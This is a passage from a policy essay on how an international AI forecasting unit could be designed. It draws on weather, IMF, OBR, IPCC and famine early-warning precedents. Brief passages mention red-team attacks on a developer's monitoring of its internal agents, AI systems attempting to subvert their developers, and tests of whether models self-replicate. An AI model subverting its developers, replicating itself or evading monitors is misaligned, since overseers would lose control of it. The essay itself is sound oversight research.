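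But the definitions have to stay the same. Bello reports that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that a new model met the literal wording of the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though the company did not think the model posed the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. If the unit had asked whether a model would cross that threshold by December, it would have had to decide which version to use.

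Charnock and colleagues also concede that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, so a developer could understate what its models can do. Inspectors could check the logs, test the unreleased model themselves and interview the people who use it. They could, for example, sample research tasks to find out whether AI systems do most AI research. They would also learn how far to trust other reports. If inspectors at three sites found that developers had understated their compute by a fifth, forecasters could correct the figures from uninspected sites.

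Companies have already agreed to something close to this voluntarily. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models for a joint risk assessment. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But the companies could decline next time, so a forecasting unit can't build a dependable data series from voluntary access.

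Inspection findings also go out of date, since time horizons could grow sixfold between annual visits. A unit would therefore do best with quarterly reports from every developer and enough inspections to deter false reporting.

### Data duties in weather and finance

Governments already send data to international organisations that make forecasts. Weather services exchange observations from ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. Since 2021, the WMO has required members to share core data free of charge and without restriction. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather data during the Cold War, mainly because both needed it. A country needs observations from thousands of kilometres away to forecast its own weather a week ahead.

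AI developers would have less reason to share data than weather services do. Details of a training run might give a rival something to copy, unlike a temperature reading. A leading company also knows more about the frontier than it could learn from a pooled forecast. Countries with no advanced developer would gain most from the exchange but have little data to offer.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty and publishes economic forecasts, can legally require its members to supply the information it considers necessary for its work. Article VIII, section 5 of its founding agreement gives it this power and lists the minimum information required, including data on gold and currency reserves, trade, national income and price indices. The IMF must allow for differences in what countries are able to provide, but members promise to be as detailed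 and accurate as practicable.

The IMF has enforced the duty to report, though slowly. In February 2013 it censured Argentina over its inflation and growth figures, after private economists had for years estimated inflation at more than double the official rate. It lifted the censure in November 2016, after a new government had repaired the statistics. Independent estimates from public data had exposed the false figures, so an AI unit has good reason to keep making its own estimates even if developers have a duty to report.

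An AI body could not copy Article VIII unchanged, however. Members do not have to give the IMF information so detailed that it reveals the affairs of individual companies. The IMF loses little from this exemption, because a national economy contains millions of firms. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so the same exemption would remove nearly everything a forecaster needs. An AI agreement would have to require data on named companies, so it would need much stronger protection for secrets.

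### Where forecasts could send inspectors

Nuclear emergencies offer a precedent for the other half of the exchange, forecasters helping a monitoring body. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other organisations asked the WMO to carry early warnings of nuclear accidents on its communications network. Some countries with little forecasting capacity also wanted to know where radioactive material would drift. In 1989 the weather services of France, Canada and the United Kingdom became designated centres for such forecasts, under interim arrangements between the WMO and the IAEA. By 2021 there were ten designated centres.

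Designation also solved the problem of competing advice. When oil wells burned after the 1991 Gulf War, several organisations issued smoke forecasts, many of them misleading, and people on the ground had no recognised way to tell which to trust.

In a nuclear emergency, the IAEA can ask the centres for maps of the likely plume. At first nobody may know how much material has escaped, so the centres assume a standard release of one unit over six hours. The map then shows where the material will go and how thinly it will spread, and officials can scale up its figures once they learn from the site how much escaped. An AI forecasting unit with no information from inside the companies would be in much the same position. It could estimate how fast capabilities were growing, but would need inspectors to tell it the current level.

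Forecasts could help a monitoring body divide its inspectors among sites. Suppose it can carry out ten inspections next year. The unit estimates the chance of a violation at each of three sites, and member states score the harm an undetected violation would cause, because that judgment depends partly on values.

| Site | Chance of a violation | Harm if undetected | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
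| A: very large data centre, good record | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| B: medium data centre, late with its reports | 20% | 30 | 6 |
| C: small research cluster | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |

If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding an existing violation, and finding it prevents the harm, the first inspection at A prevents 5 points of expected harm, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. At B the figures are 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the body makes each inspection where it would prevent the most expected harm, A and B get five each and C gets none, which prevents 15.5 points in total. If the body had considered only the chance of a violation, it would have made most of its inspections at B and neglected the site where a violation would do the most damage.

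C's operators may realise that no inspectors are coming. A developer with something to hide could then rent C. The unit would not find out, because it would receive no inspection results from C that could contradict its 2% forecast, and the forecast would seem more accurate each year.

The body could instead direct seven inspections, four to A and three to B, and choose the site for each of the other three at random. C would then have a 70% chance of at least one visit. If the unit's estimates are right, this plan prevents 15.3 points of expected harm, slightly less than the 15.5 prevented by the fully directed plan. If the real chance of a violation at C is 40%, it prevents 16.9, while the fully directed plan still prevents 15.5. The random visits also provide a fair sample for scoring the unit's forecasts. The IAEA already makes some inspections at random and at short notice.

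The example assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding a violation, which favours repeat visits. But if inspectors miss a violation once, it may be hidden well enough that they would miss it five times. The body might therefore spread its inspections more widely, or send a different kind of team on the second visit.

Forecasts could also show which tests to build next. In May 2026, according to Bello, METR put an early version of Mythos Preview at a time horizon of about 17 hours, but warned that its measurements were unreliable above 16 hours. The best systems had reached about 12 hours in February. At a doubling time of 4.6 to 6.6 months, a forecaster would have expected them to pass 16 hours in two to three months. That forecast would have been right, but two or three months is probably too short to write a large set of longer tasks and time experts on them. The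 unit would need to look further ahead and estimate when each of the monitoring body's tests would stop giving useful results.

Inspectors would have to run their tests the same way everywhere. Researchers at Fudan University in China found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none could. If two inspection teams disagreed like this, a forecaster might mistake a difference in method for a change in the technology.

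The unit could also advise on which indicators to start collecting. For example, it might forecast a 30% chance that AI systems will do most AI research by the end of 2028, without knowing what share they do now. It might think there is a one-in-three chance that the share is already 40%, which would raise its forecast to 60%, and a two-in-three chance that it is only 10%, which would lower the forecast to 15%. Measuring the share would then be clearly worthwhile, because states would probably prepare differently for 60% than for 15%. A more exact count of chips would be less urgent if it moved the forecast only from 30% to 31%.

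Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects. They consider several promising for confidential reports to governments, including the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert their developers, and how companies divide their compute. They recommend using several measures together. For instance, greater use of AI in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if inspectors also found more defects in AI-generated work.

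Companies may not want to collect these figures unless their rivals do too. Sarma and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because a company that reports rapid automation could attract regulators or alert competitors while its rivals say nothing. Requiring all companies to report the figures would partly solve this problem, but states would still have to decide what the figures mean. Anthropic has published measures of AI's role in its own research but has not proposed levels that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

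### When the forecast reveals the secret

The hardest problem is that companies and states may refuse to give inspectors data that also feeds published forecasts, because even a single number can reveal a secret. If the unit gives a company a 30% chance of finishing a new model by June, then raises it to 80% a week after inspectors visit, competitors and investors can guess what the inspectors saw. Charnock and colleagues warn that news that a company is moving compute towards internal research could also push its rivals to accelerate.

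The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would give inspectors supervised access to training data, with a log of who looked at it, but would bar the monitoring body from sharing information about a declared run unless it found a violation. This strict rule would give developers more reason to cooperate. Forecasters inside the body could perhaps read the reports, but might be unable to publish any estimate that relied on them.

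One safeguard is to publish only totals for the whole industry, as Chan and colleagues suggest. Totals offer less protection when few companies contribute. With two contributors, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's, and if one company accounts for 80% of the total, everyone roughly knows its figure. National statistics offices withhold such totals for these reasons, and the unit would sometimes have to do the same.

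Delaying publication works for information that ages slowly, such as which existing model a company used to derive a new one. It works less well for capabilities, because a time horizon published six months late could be too low by a factor of 2.5. The unit could instead publish broad ranges on fixed dates, so that a change in its forecast would not point to a particular inspection.

The monitoring body could also keep forecasters away from company records. Forecasters would send inspectors precise questions, such as what share of a developer's AI research is done by AI systems, and receive only a range in reply (under 25%, 25% to 50%, or over 50%). Abaluck's proposal for automated insider forecasts would use AI to draw on inside information. Either way, someone independent would have to check that the answers were honest.

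The unit could also issue two forecasts, a public one based on public data and a confidential one for member states. The confidential forecast would let governments act on better information, but some of them support companies that compete with the ones inspected. A developer may trust the inspectors and still expect the confidential forecast to reach its rivals.

Penalties would discourage refusal, and the unit could respond to missing data by widening its forecast range and naming the developer that withheld the data. If the two uses of the data still conflict, the body should give priority to inspection, because forecasters can work with ranges and old figures, while inspectors have no substitute for access. The agreement would need an exception for serious and immediate danger, since states would be unlikely to accept a rule that stopped inspectors from warning them.

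## Where the unit would sit and who could overrule it

A forecasting unit that received inspectors' answers, even as broad ranges, would hold information that could move share prices and embarrass governments. States and companies would have good reason to try to influence it. Nearly every proposal for an expert body on AI includes independence as a requirement, but the word covers several powers, and an organisation can have some without the others.

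### The parts of independence

A forecaster's independence depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who appoints and dismisses the forecasters? A director who needs one government's support for a second term has a reason not to upset it.
2. Who pays? A sponsor that can cut the budget every year may not need any other power.
3. Who sets the questions? A government that can't change a forecast about its leading AI company may still be able to stop the unit from making one.
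4. Who may edit the text? This includes the power to delay a forecast or refuse to publish it.
5. Who evaluates the results? Forecasters who mark their own work can put every error down to bad luck.

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and the public finances, has a mixture of these powers. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, appoints its chair with the agreement of a committee of MPs. The Treasury funds it. By law it may not examine policies other than the government's own, so it can't tell voters what an opposition party's budget would do. But ministers can't rewrite its forecasts, and it publishes a log of its substantive contacts with them and their advisers, as it did with its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025).

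### Four designs

States could make the unit a permanent office inside the monitoring body or a separate scientific panel whose members keep their other jobs. They could instead link national centres, such as AI safety institutes, through a small secretariat. Or the monitoring body could write the questions and pay outside forecasters to answer them. The arrangements below are the most likely for each design, but the founding agreement could change any of them.

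| | Inside office | Scientific panel | National centres | Outside contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The body's head or governing board | Governments, from a list of experts | Each government, for its own centre | The contractor |
| Who pays | The body's regular budget | The UN or donors | Each government | The body, by contract |
| Who sets the questions | The body and its member states | Mostly the panel | The centres jointly | The body |
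| Who may edit | Senior managers, unless the rules forbid it | The panel, and governments if they approve the text | Each centre, under pressure at home | The contractor, but the body can decline to publish |
| Who evaluates | An internal or outside evaluator | Often nobody | The centres, by comparing results | The body, by scoring the answers |

The designs also differ in what forecasters could see. An inside office could read inspection findings without the findings going to another organisation. A national centre would know most about its own country's companies, but most countries have no such centre. Contractors would see the least. They are also the easiest to replace, which is useful if their forecasts are poor but a risk if their forecasts are unwelcome.

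Nobody has tried these designs for AI forecasting. The best evidence comes from public finance, where governments and international organisations have forecast growth and deficits for decades under different arrangements, and researchers have compared the forecasts with what happened.

### Forecasting inside the IMF

The International Monetary Fund is the closest precedent for an inside office, because it monitors its members' economies, forecasts their growth and negotiates the terms of its loans. *IMF Forecasts* (2014), by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, examined how well this arrangement works. The evaluation office has worked independently of the Fund's management since 2001, and at arm's length from the board that represents its members.

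The Fund's routine forecasts were fairly good. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, the median forecast of next year's growth, made each spring from 1991 to 2011, was about 0.3 percentage points too high. Almost all of this error came from recessions, when the median forecast was more than six points too high. In other years the median error was zero. Private forecasters also missed the recessions and were about as accurate overall.

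The IMF's growth forecasts were too optimistic for the loan programmes that involved the most money. In *IMF Forecasts in the Context of Program Countries*, Luna (2014) studied 103 programmes approved between 2002 and 2011 and found no significant optimism about growth in ordinary ones. In "exceptional access" programmes, which exceeded the Fund's normal lending limits, growth in the current year fell about 2.8 percentage points short of the forecast, after adjusting for how far ahead each forecast was made. These programmes made up less than 15% of the total but about 85% of the money. The bias had practically disappeared by the first review, usually about three months later.

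Officials told Luna that IMF staff typically arrived with a more cautious forecast than the government's, and the two sides settled on something more optimistic. An optimistic figure made it easier to win support for the loan from the country's parliament and the IMF's own board. Other forecasts were too pessimistic when that was useful. Forecasts of the budget balance, for example, tended to be too low, which made the deficit target easier to meet. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Forecasts in the Context of IMF-Supported Programs* notes that "negotiation" is standard IMF language and doesn't imply that anyone traded favours.

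The Fund's optimism could also have more innocent explanations. Countries that need very large loans are in crisis, their data are often poor, and a loan forecast assumes that the government will carry out its promises. Luna could compare the Fund with private forecasters in only nine exceptional cases, and the Fund was more optimistic in four of them, which is weak evidence of political pressure by itself. But later evaluations also found optimism, and over a wider range of loans. A 2021 study by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that, in programmes from 2008 to 2019, about half the countries grew at least half a percentage point a year more slowly than forecast, and a quarter fell short by more than one and a half points. The evaluators blamed modelling errors, but their case studies also suggested that politics in the negotiations had played a significant role.

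*The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Montiel, Cohen-Setton and Li, 2024) looked at 38 exceptional loans approved up to 2023 and found that growth and budget results were again weaker than forecast. Some observers suspected that staff had "reverse engineered" their assessments of whether a country qualified, so that a loan could go ahead. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (2024) found no direct evidence of this, but concluded that such cases had damaged the Fund's reputation.

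The contrast between routine and loan forecasts suggests that an in-house forecasting office can work if its forecasters stay out of negotiations. An AI monitoring body wouldn't lend money, but it might make similar deals. For example, a developer might offer inspectors early access to its next model if the body accepts the developer's own estimate that the model will stay below a capability threshold. A forecaster on the negotiating team would then be under the same pressure as an IMF economist negotiating a loan. The unit should therefore record its forecast before talks begin and leave the negotiating to other staff.

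Distance from governments would not remove every pressure on forecasters. IMF economists have to justify forecasts that differ from other people's, so they can avoid scrutiny by staying close to the consensus. The evaluators thought that staff might also expect more blame for predicting a recession that never came than for missing one. Someone in an AI unit who expected a sudden jump in capabilities could hold back for the same reasons. Staff might be bolder if they submitted their probabilities anonymously and the unit published the median and the spread.

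The IMF's record also supports outside evaluation. IMF staff review long-running and exceptional loans afterwards, and are instructed to check the forecasts. Of 42 such reviews completed between 2006 and 2013, only one used statistical tests. Most of the others listed the surprises that had thrown the forecast off, a method that could not reveal a consistent bias. Much of the research that did compare programmes came from inside the IMF, according to Luna, and by 2002 it had found that growth forecasts in big programmes were over-optimistic. The Fund therefore knew how to test its forecasts properly, but the independent evaluators still judged the reviews' analysis of them "somewhat pro forma".

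### Taking forecasts away from ministers

National finance ministries have an even stronger temptation to be optimistic, because a minister who expects more revenue can spend more now. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Jeffrey Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. On average, forecasts of the budget balance were too optimistic by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms and also in euro-area countries, which had agreed to limit their deficits. A government there could appear to meet the limit by forecasting more growth instead of cutting spending.

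That last result should worry anyone who wants to base AI rules on forecasts. When a rule depends on a forecast, the people subject to the rule have a reason to try to distort the forecast, so a unit may need more protection once its work has legal consequences than when it only published reports.

Frankel's exception was Chile, which depends heavily on copper. From 2000 its budget rule tied spending to the revenue the government would collect if copper sold at its long-run price and the economy were producing at its normal level. A panel of outside experts estimated the long-run price, and officials discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest. A second panel supplied estimates for normal output. Ministers therefore could not simply assume, as they would have liked, that a high copper price was permanent. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic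 even in booms, and the government saved much of its windfall in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

The panels protected only the numbers they controlled. The finance ministry still forecast tax revenue, and in 2024 revenue fell well short of its projection. Largely as a result, Chile's deficit, adjusted for copper prices and the economic cycle, exceeded 3% of GDP against a target of 1.9%. A monitoring body that copied Chile would have to identify the few figures its decisions depend on, such as the growth rate of training compute, and have outsiders estimate them.

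Under EU Regulation 473/2013, euro-area governments must base their draft budgets on macroeconomic forecasts that an independent body has produced or endorsed. That body must have a legal basis, adequate resources and access to information. It must take no instructions from the budget authorities and be free to speak in public. An AI monitoring body could ask a small outside panel to endorse its forecasting unit's work, which would cost less than a second forecasting staff. The panel would probably catch an absurd forecast, but it would find it harder to reject forecasts that were always at the convenient end of a reasonable range.

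### The Office for Budget Responsibility

In 2010 Britain's Chancellor, George Osborne, created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) and made it responsible for the official forecasts that Treasury ministers had previously controlled. The government normally adopts the OBR's figures, but may disagree if it explains why to Parliament. This is a useful model for overruling a forecaster, because ministers can act on a different view but cannot publish it under the OBR's name.

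In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then UK Chancellor, announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), although the OBR had offered to prepare one, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. A law passed in 2024 now requires the OBR to assess measures of that size even if the Treasury doesn't ask. An AI forecasting unit would likewise need the right to publish on its own initiative, because otherwise states could avoid an unwelcome forecast by not requesting it.

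The OBR must also assess the accuracy of its past forecasts at least once a year, according to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Its recent record is mixed. The economy grew by 1.4% in 2025, against a forecast of 2%, and borrowing was about £60 billion higher than first forecast, according to GB News' *Rachel Reeves under pressure as UK borrowing £60BILLION higher than first thought*. The OBR has to assume that the government will keep to its existing policies, so its forecast did not include the roughly £70 billion of spending that a later budget added. This accounts for part of the gap in borrowing. Inflation and interest rates also stayed higher than the OBR expected.

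Independence from ministers did not prevent the OBR's longest-running error. For most of its existence, its economists shared the optimistic assumption, without any political pressure, that growth in productivity (output per hour worked) would recover towards Britain's pre-2008 rate. It mostly did not, and in November 2025 the OBR cut its medium-term forecast for productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, to 1% a year.

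Independence does make clear who has to answer for such errors. When a member of the House of Lords asked in March 2026 how accurate the forecasts were, the Treasury minister replied that they were the OBR's responsibility and that it had to explain the differences (Livermore, 2026, *Office for Budget Responsibility*).

### The forecast that came out early

On 26 November 2025 the OBR's forecast, which described the budget in detail, became available online almost an hour before the Chancellor was due to deliver her budget speech. The document's web address followed the same pattern as those of earlier editions, so outsiders could guess it. According to the BBC's timeline (2025), they made 44 failed attempts that morning before one succeeded, and the file stayed online for 33 minutes after the first successful access. The disclosure set off frantic trading. The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed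 on Wordpress* traced the leak to a badly configured website add-on and weak server controls.

Investigators called this the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history (PoliticsHome, *Budget Leak Was Worst Error In The OBR's History, Says Investigation*). The chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week (RNZ, *Head of UK budget watchdog quits after early release*, 2025). The investigators suggested moving the OBR's publishing to a government web domain or having the Treasury publish its two yearly forecasts, according to Nation.Cymru. By June 2026 the OBR had tightened security and was using both the government's website and its own as an interim arrangement (OBR, *Response to the November 2025 Economic and fiscal outlook publication error*, 2026). Jonathan Haskel, the new chair, presented the OBR's October 2026 forecast.

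Small independent bodies have to run their own websites, security and payrolls, or borrow them from the organisation they are supposed to be independent of. This choice would be harder for an AI forecasting unit, because foreign intelligence services would want its confidential forecasts. The unit could reasonably use the monitoring body's secure systems if a written agreement gave the body control of the computers but not of the forecasts. For example, the body's staff might run the server but have no power to hold back a forecast past its scheduled release time.

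### When governments approve the text

The IPCC gives governments far more power than the OBR does. Governments help define what each report will cover. Scientists then assess the published research and write a long report with a summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 states approve the summary line by line, while the scientists make sure it stays consistent with the full report. Each cycle takes five to seven years.

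There is a good case for this. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), from the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, recommends a similar role for governments in a UN assessment of AI. It argues that scientific rigour alone doesn't persuade governments to act on a finding. Governments that have approved a report treat it as their own, and IPCC findings pass directly into national and international policy. The negotiation is also useful because the officials get to know each other and meet again in other talks.

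Having states approve a forecast could help in several ways. If states had approved a forecast that twelve companies would be able to exceed a compute threshold by 2029, their diplomats could hardly argue a month later that the rule need cover only three. Officials who have spent days arguing over a probability also understand what it means and what it depends on, which few readers of a finished report do. Countries with no AI analysts of their own would have a chance to question the people who made the forecast. Approval could also act as a check on the experts, who have their own values and blind spots and cannot be voted out. In a negotiation, an approximate forecast that both the United States and China accept might be more useful than an accurate one that either rejects.

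The costs are delay and dilution. Approval sessions at the IPCC have become more difficult as climate change has become more politicised, writes Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Pouget and colleagues thought the danger was greatest where the uncertainty was, "such as assigning likelihoods to future scenarios", which would be a large part of a forecasting unit's job. (The IPCC itself has avoided giving probabilities for its emissions scenarios.)

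Negotiators can settle a dispute over a sentence by making it vaguer, but they can settle a dispute over a probability only by changing the number. Suppose the unit believes an event has a 60% chance, and states bargain it down to 40%. If the unit was right, the change worsens the expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.28. Worse, nobody could tell from the published record whether the forecasters or the diplomats were inaccurate. If approval took six months, a twelve-month forecast would also lose half its lead time before anyone could use it.

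Governments can take part without voting on every line. On the biodiversity panel, IPBES, states approve the summaries but usually in less detail, and reports take about three years. Governments have a smaller role in the UN committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR. They provide data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the result, which the General Assembly then acknowledges in a resolution. Pouget and colleagues thought this would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it avoids questions of economic benefit. They may well be right about a broad assessment of AI, but a forecasting unit has a narrower task. UNSCEAR's division of labour would give states a say in the unit's questions without letting them change its forecasts.

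Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one with governments over several years, and independent scientists would produce a yearly one on the risks of advanced AI. They put forecasting in the scientists' report because governments could more easily politicise it in the UN's.

### The dispute over the UN Panel

States did not follow this advice and created one UN Panel, which issues a yearly report that governments cannot edit. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that the Panel's independence from governments was contentious. The bloc wanted a limited way for states to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence.

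The two sides agreed more readily on limiting the UN's own role. UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donor money, and Oweke describes them lobbying governments and giving self-serving advice. States therefore restricted the UN to administrative and logistical support, and chose to draw on several agencies for it rather than on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies alone.

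At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member states decides the rules of procedure on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The resolution that created the UN Panel left open how the Panel would set its rules. The Panel therefore has more freedom than the IPCC, but no group of governments has endorsed its findings, so governments have little reason to defend them.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) offered a compromise intended to get both rigour and political support from one institution. The General Assembly would have elected a council of forty states to approve a slate of experts chosen by the Secretary-General's office, and later the experts' annual report. Any state could have added a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would have taken a two-thirds majority. Trager also worked on the 2024 paper, which had warned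 that a single UN process might fall short on all its goals.

If all forty states vote, 27 must agree to change a sentence. But the whole report also needs a two-thirds vote to pass, so 14 states could block it, and they could threaten to do so unless the experts softened a forecast themselves. A forecasting unit would be safer keeping the footnotes and dropping both votes. A state that disagreed with a 60% forecast would have to publish its own figure beside it, say 20%, and both would be scored against the outcome, so government objections would add to the record of accuracy.

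India's objection to an IMF forecast shows how little governments lose under such a rule. In October 2013, after the Fund cut its forecast of Indian growth from 5.6% to 3.8%, India's finance minister publicly told an IMF meeting that he did not share the Fund's pessimism (the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Introduction, Motivation, and Main Findings*). He also asked the Fund to review its methods, but it did not change the forecast.

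### The United States, China and everyone else

A forecasting unit would have little influence without the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, and each would suspect the other of steering it. The Trump administration has already objected to how the UN chose its Panel. No host would satisfy everyone. Pouget and colleagues considered three candidates to host their independent report. They judged the OECD the most competent, but thought it unlikely that China could join as an equal partner. Of the other two, the network of AI safety institutes was a small group of rich, friendly countries. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, was less politically contentious but depended on funding for individual projects.

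If both powers had to approve the unit's director, either could close the unit by blocking appointments. The United States blocked new judges on the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear appeals. If states insist on joint approval, the agreement should keep the old director in office until a successor arrives.

Openness would probably do more than balanced appointments, since American and Chinese analysts could rerun any forecast that relied on published data. They could not rerun forecasts that relied on confidential inspection data, so the unit might let a small group of vetted reviewers from both countries examine that work on site.

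For developing countries, the choice of questions may matter more than the choice of forecasters. Pouget and colleagues observed that many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about the most advanced systems, and would resent a process that covered only those systems. A unit run by a few rich countries might publish monthly forecasts of training compute but never forecast when AI models will work reliably in Hausa or Bengali. To address this, member states could give each region the right to propose a fixed number of questions a year.

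Regional representation among the forecasters matters too, particularly for forecasts of how AI will affect jobs or farming in places with poor data. Morse and colleagues would reserve three or four council seats for each region and ensure that leading AI countries also had seats. Because regional quotas don't guarantee forecasting skill, the unit could recruit widely, train people, and give more weight over time to those who score well, wherever they come from.

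### Experts who work for AI companies

Governments broadly agreed that the UN Panel should be independent of large technology companies. But Oweke reports that four of its forty members hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States, and that some of these companies are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The resolution lets no more than two members share an employer but sets no limit for the industry as a whole, so twenty companies could in principle fill all forty seats.

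Morse and colleagues would exclude from the main committee anyone who currently works in industry or government, or who earns substantial consulting income from either. Former employees could serve. Each working group of 15 to 20 experts could include up to three people with industry ties, and companies would have a separate advisory council. Company researchers know things about the most advanced systems that nobody else does, so excluding them completely might free the panel of conflicts of interest but leave it out of date.

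The damage a few conflicted forecasters can do depends partly on how the unit combines forecasts. If four experts out of forty say 90% when they believe 30%, the average rises by six percentage points. The median moves much less, about two places up the ranked list of the other 36 answers. Their influence in discussion could be greater, since colleagues without inside knowledge may defer to them. The unit could collect everyone's probabilities before and after the discussion, then check whether the group moved towards the insiders and whether this improved the forecasts.

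Forecasters who own shares in AI companies could profit from their own forecasts, so the unit should ban staff from trading those shares and publish their other interests. AI companies, and donors with a stake in them, should not pay for particular forecasts, because that would also create a conflict of interest. Funding the unit from a share of the monitoring body's regular budget, fixed for four or five years, would be safer than relying on yearly grants from anyone.

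### Choosing a design

Experience in public finance favours a small office inside the monitoring body, mainly because no other design would give forecasters regular access to inspection findings. Its director could serve a single fixed term of six or seven years. States would propose questions, but the office could add its own, and nobody outside it could change or delay an answer. An evaluator who reported to the member states, not to the head of the monitoring body, would score the forecasts.

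The office should also have competition, which could come from outside contractors answering the same questions from public data. Luna reports that Jon Faust's 2013 review of IMF forecasts made a similar suggestion, which was to pay an external forecaster to prepare some of them. If the office's forecasts were consistently less accurate than the contractors' and closer to what governments wanted, the evaluator would have evidence of political pressure. More accurate forecasts from the office would suggest that the inspection data was useful.

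If states refused to create an office they couldn't control, they could begin with the contractors alone, which would require a modest budget and a list of questions but no treaty. The contractors would have to forecast without the confidential information, and the body could still end their contract after an embarrassing forecast. A multi-year contract with fixed publication dates would make that harder to do quietly.

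## Warnings and pre-agreed responses

Governments may not act on an accurate and timely warning, even one from an independent unit. This has happened repeatedly with famine, which the United States has paid specialists to forecast since the 1980s. Some relief agencies now agree on their response in advance, so that a forecast can trigger funding without a new political decision.

### How analysts forecast famine

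The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) began about 40 years ago as a service for USAID, then the US government's aid agency. Its analysts compare satellite images, crop reports, market prices and reports of conflict with what is normal for the season. They write down assumptions about the coming months, such as how much rain will fall, what grain will cost and whether fighting will close the roads. They use these to estimate how much food households in each area will be able to grow or buy, and place the area on a five-phase scale. The worst phase, Famine, roughly means that a fifth of households have almost no food, 30% of children are acutely malnourished and two people in every 10,000 die each day.

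FEWS NET's forecasts often identify major crises up to nine months ahead, according to NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026). Its June 2026 outlook for Somalia, *Multiple areas across the south face a risk of Famine* (2026), runs to January 2027 and gives a "most likely scenario", the assumptions behind it and the events that would change it. This scenario is closer to a forecast, because the analysts consider it more likely than the alternatives.

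Famine warnings are often conditional and rarely include a probability. In April, FEWS NET's *Bay Bakool agropastoral areas face risk of Famine if gu rains underperform* (2026) described a "credible risk" of Famine in parts of southern Somalia if the main rains were poor. Donors could not tell whether the phrase meant a 10% or a 40% chance.

### Somalia, 2010–11

FEWS NET and a UN-run food security unit for Somalia began warning of a crisis in August 2010. Over the next eleven months they issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and aid agencies (Bailey 2012, *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*). In February 2011 FEWS NET warned that poor rains from April to June could cause a severe crisis, and in March it warned specifically of famine. The rains failed, and on 20 July the UN declared famine in two regions. It added four more areas over the next two months.

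About 258,000 people died. According to *Facing famine*, the evidence suggests that the death rate had already peaked when the UN declared famine, so most of the help came too late for those who died. Donors had hardly reacted to the warnings, but in the month after the declaration on 20 July they gave $316 million to the year's appeal for Somalia, which had received $309 million until then.

FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) concludes that better warnings will not prevent such disasters unless someone has an incentive to act on them. FEWS NET was judging its own work, but outside researchers also found the warnings timely and sound.

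Bailey interviewed 30 people who worked for donors, aid agencies and early-warning services, and found that officials had good personal reasons to wait. They could be blamed for wasting money if they released it and no famine followed, whereas if they waited and famine came, they shared the blame with every other donor. Preventing a famine brought little credit, because nobody could prove that it would have happened. The form of the warnings was also a problem. One donor called the February warning "not useful to unlock resources", because it was about rain, while donors responded to figures for deaths and malnutrition.

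Aid agencies had similar problems. Staff who forwarded a warning by email could feel they had done their part, and it was often unclear who at headquarters was supposed to decide. One interviewee could not find out whether anyone had made a decision, because the agency kept no record.

Another, more respectable reason to delay is that relief budgets are limited, so money spent on people who may go hungry in six months is not available for people who are hungry now. *Five levels of famine prevention* describes this trade-off as a continuing obstacle to early action.

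But Bailey thinks politics mattered most. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas, and under US law aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if supplies reached the group. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the United States withdrew support. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, had left in January 2010 after attacks on its staff and reports of stolen food, and al-Shabaab then banned it from returning.

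*The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) argues that agencies need five things to respond in time: a presence in the area, access to the people in need, money, the capacity to deliver help, and legal protection. All five were in doubt in Somalia. Agencies did not raise their funding appeal as the warnings grew worse, because they thought it politically unrealistic to ask for more.

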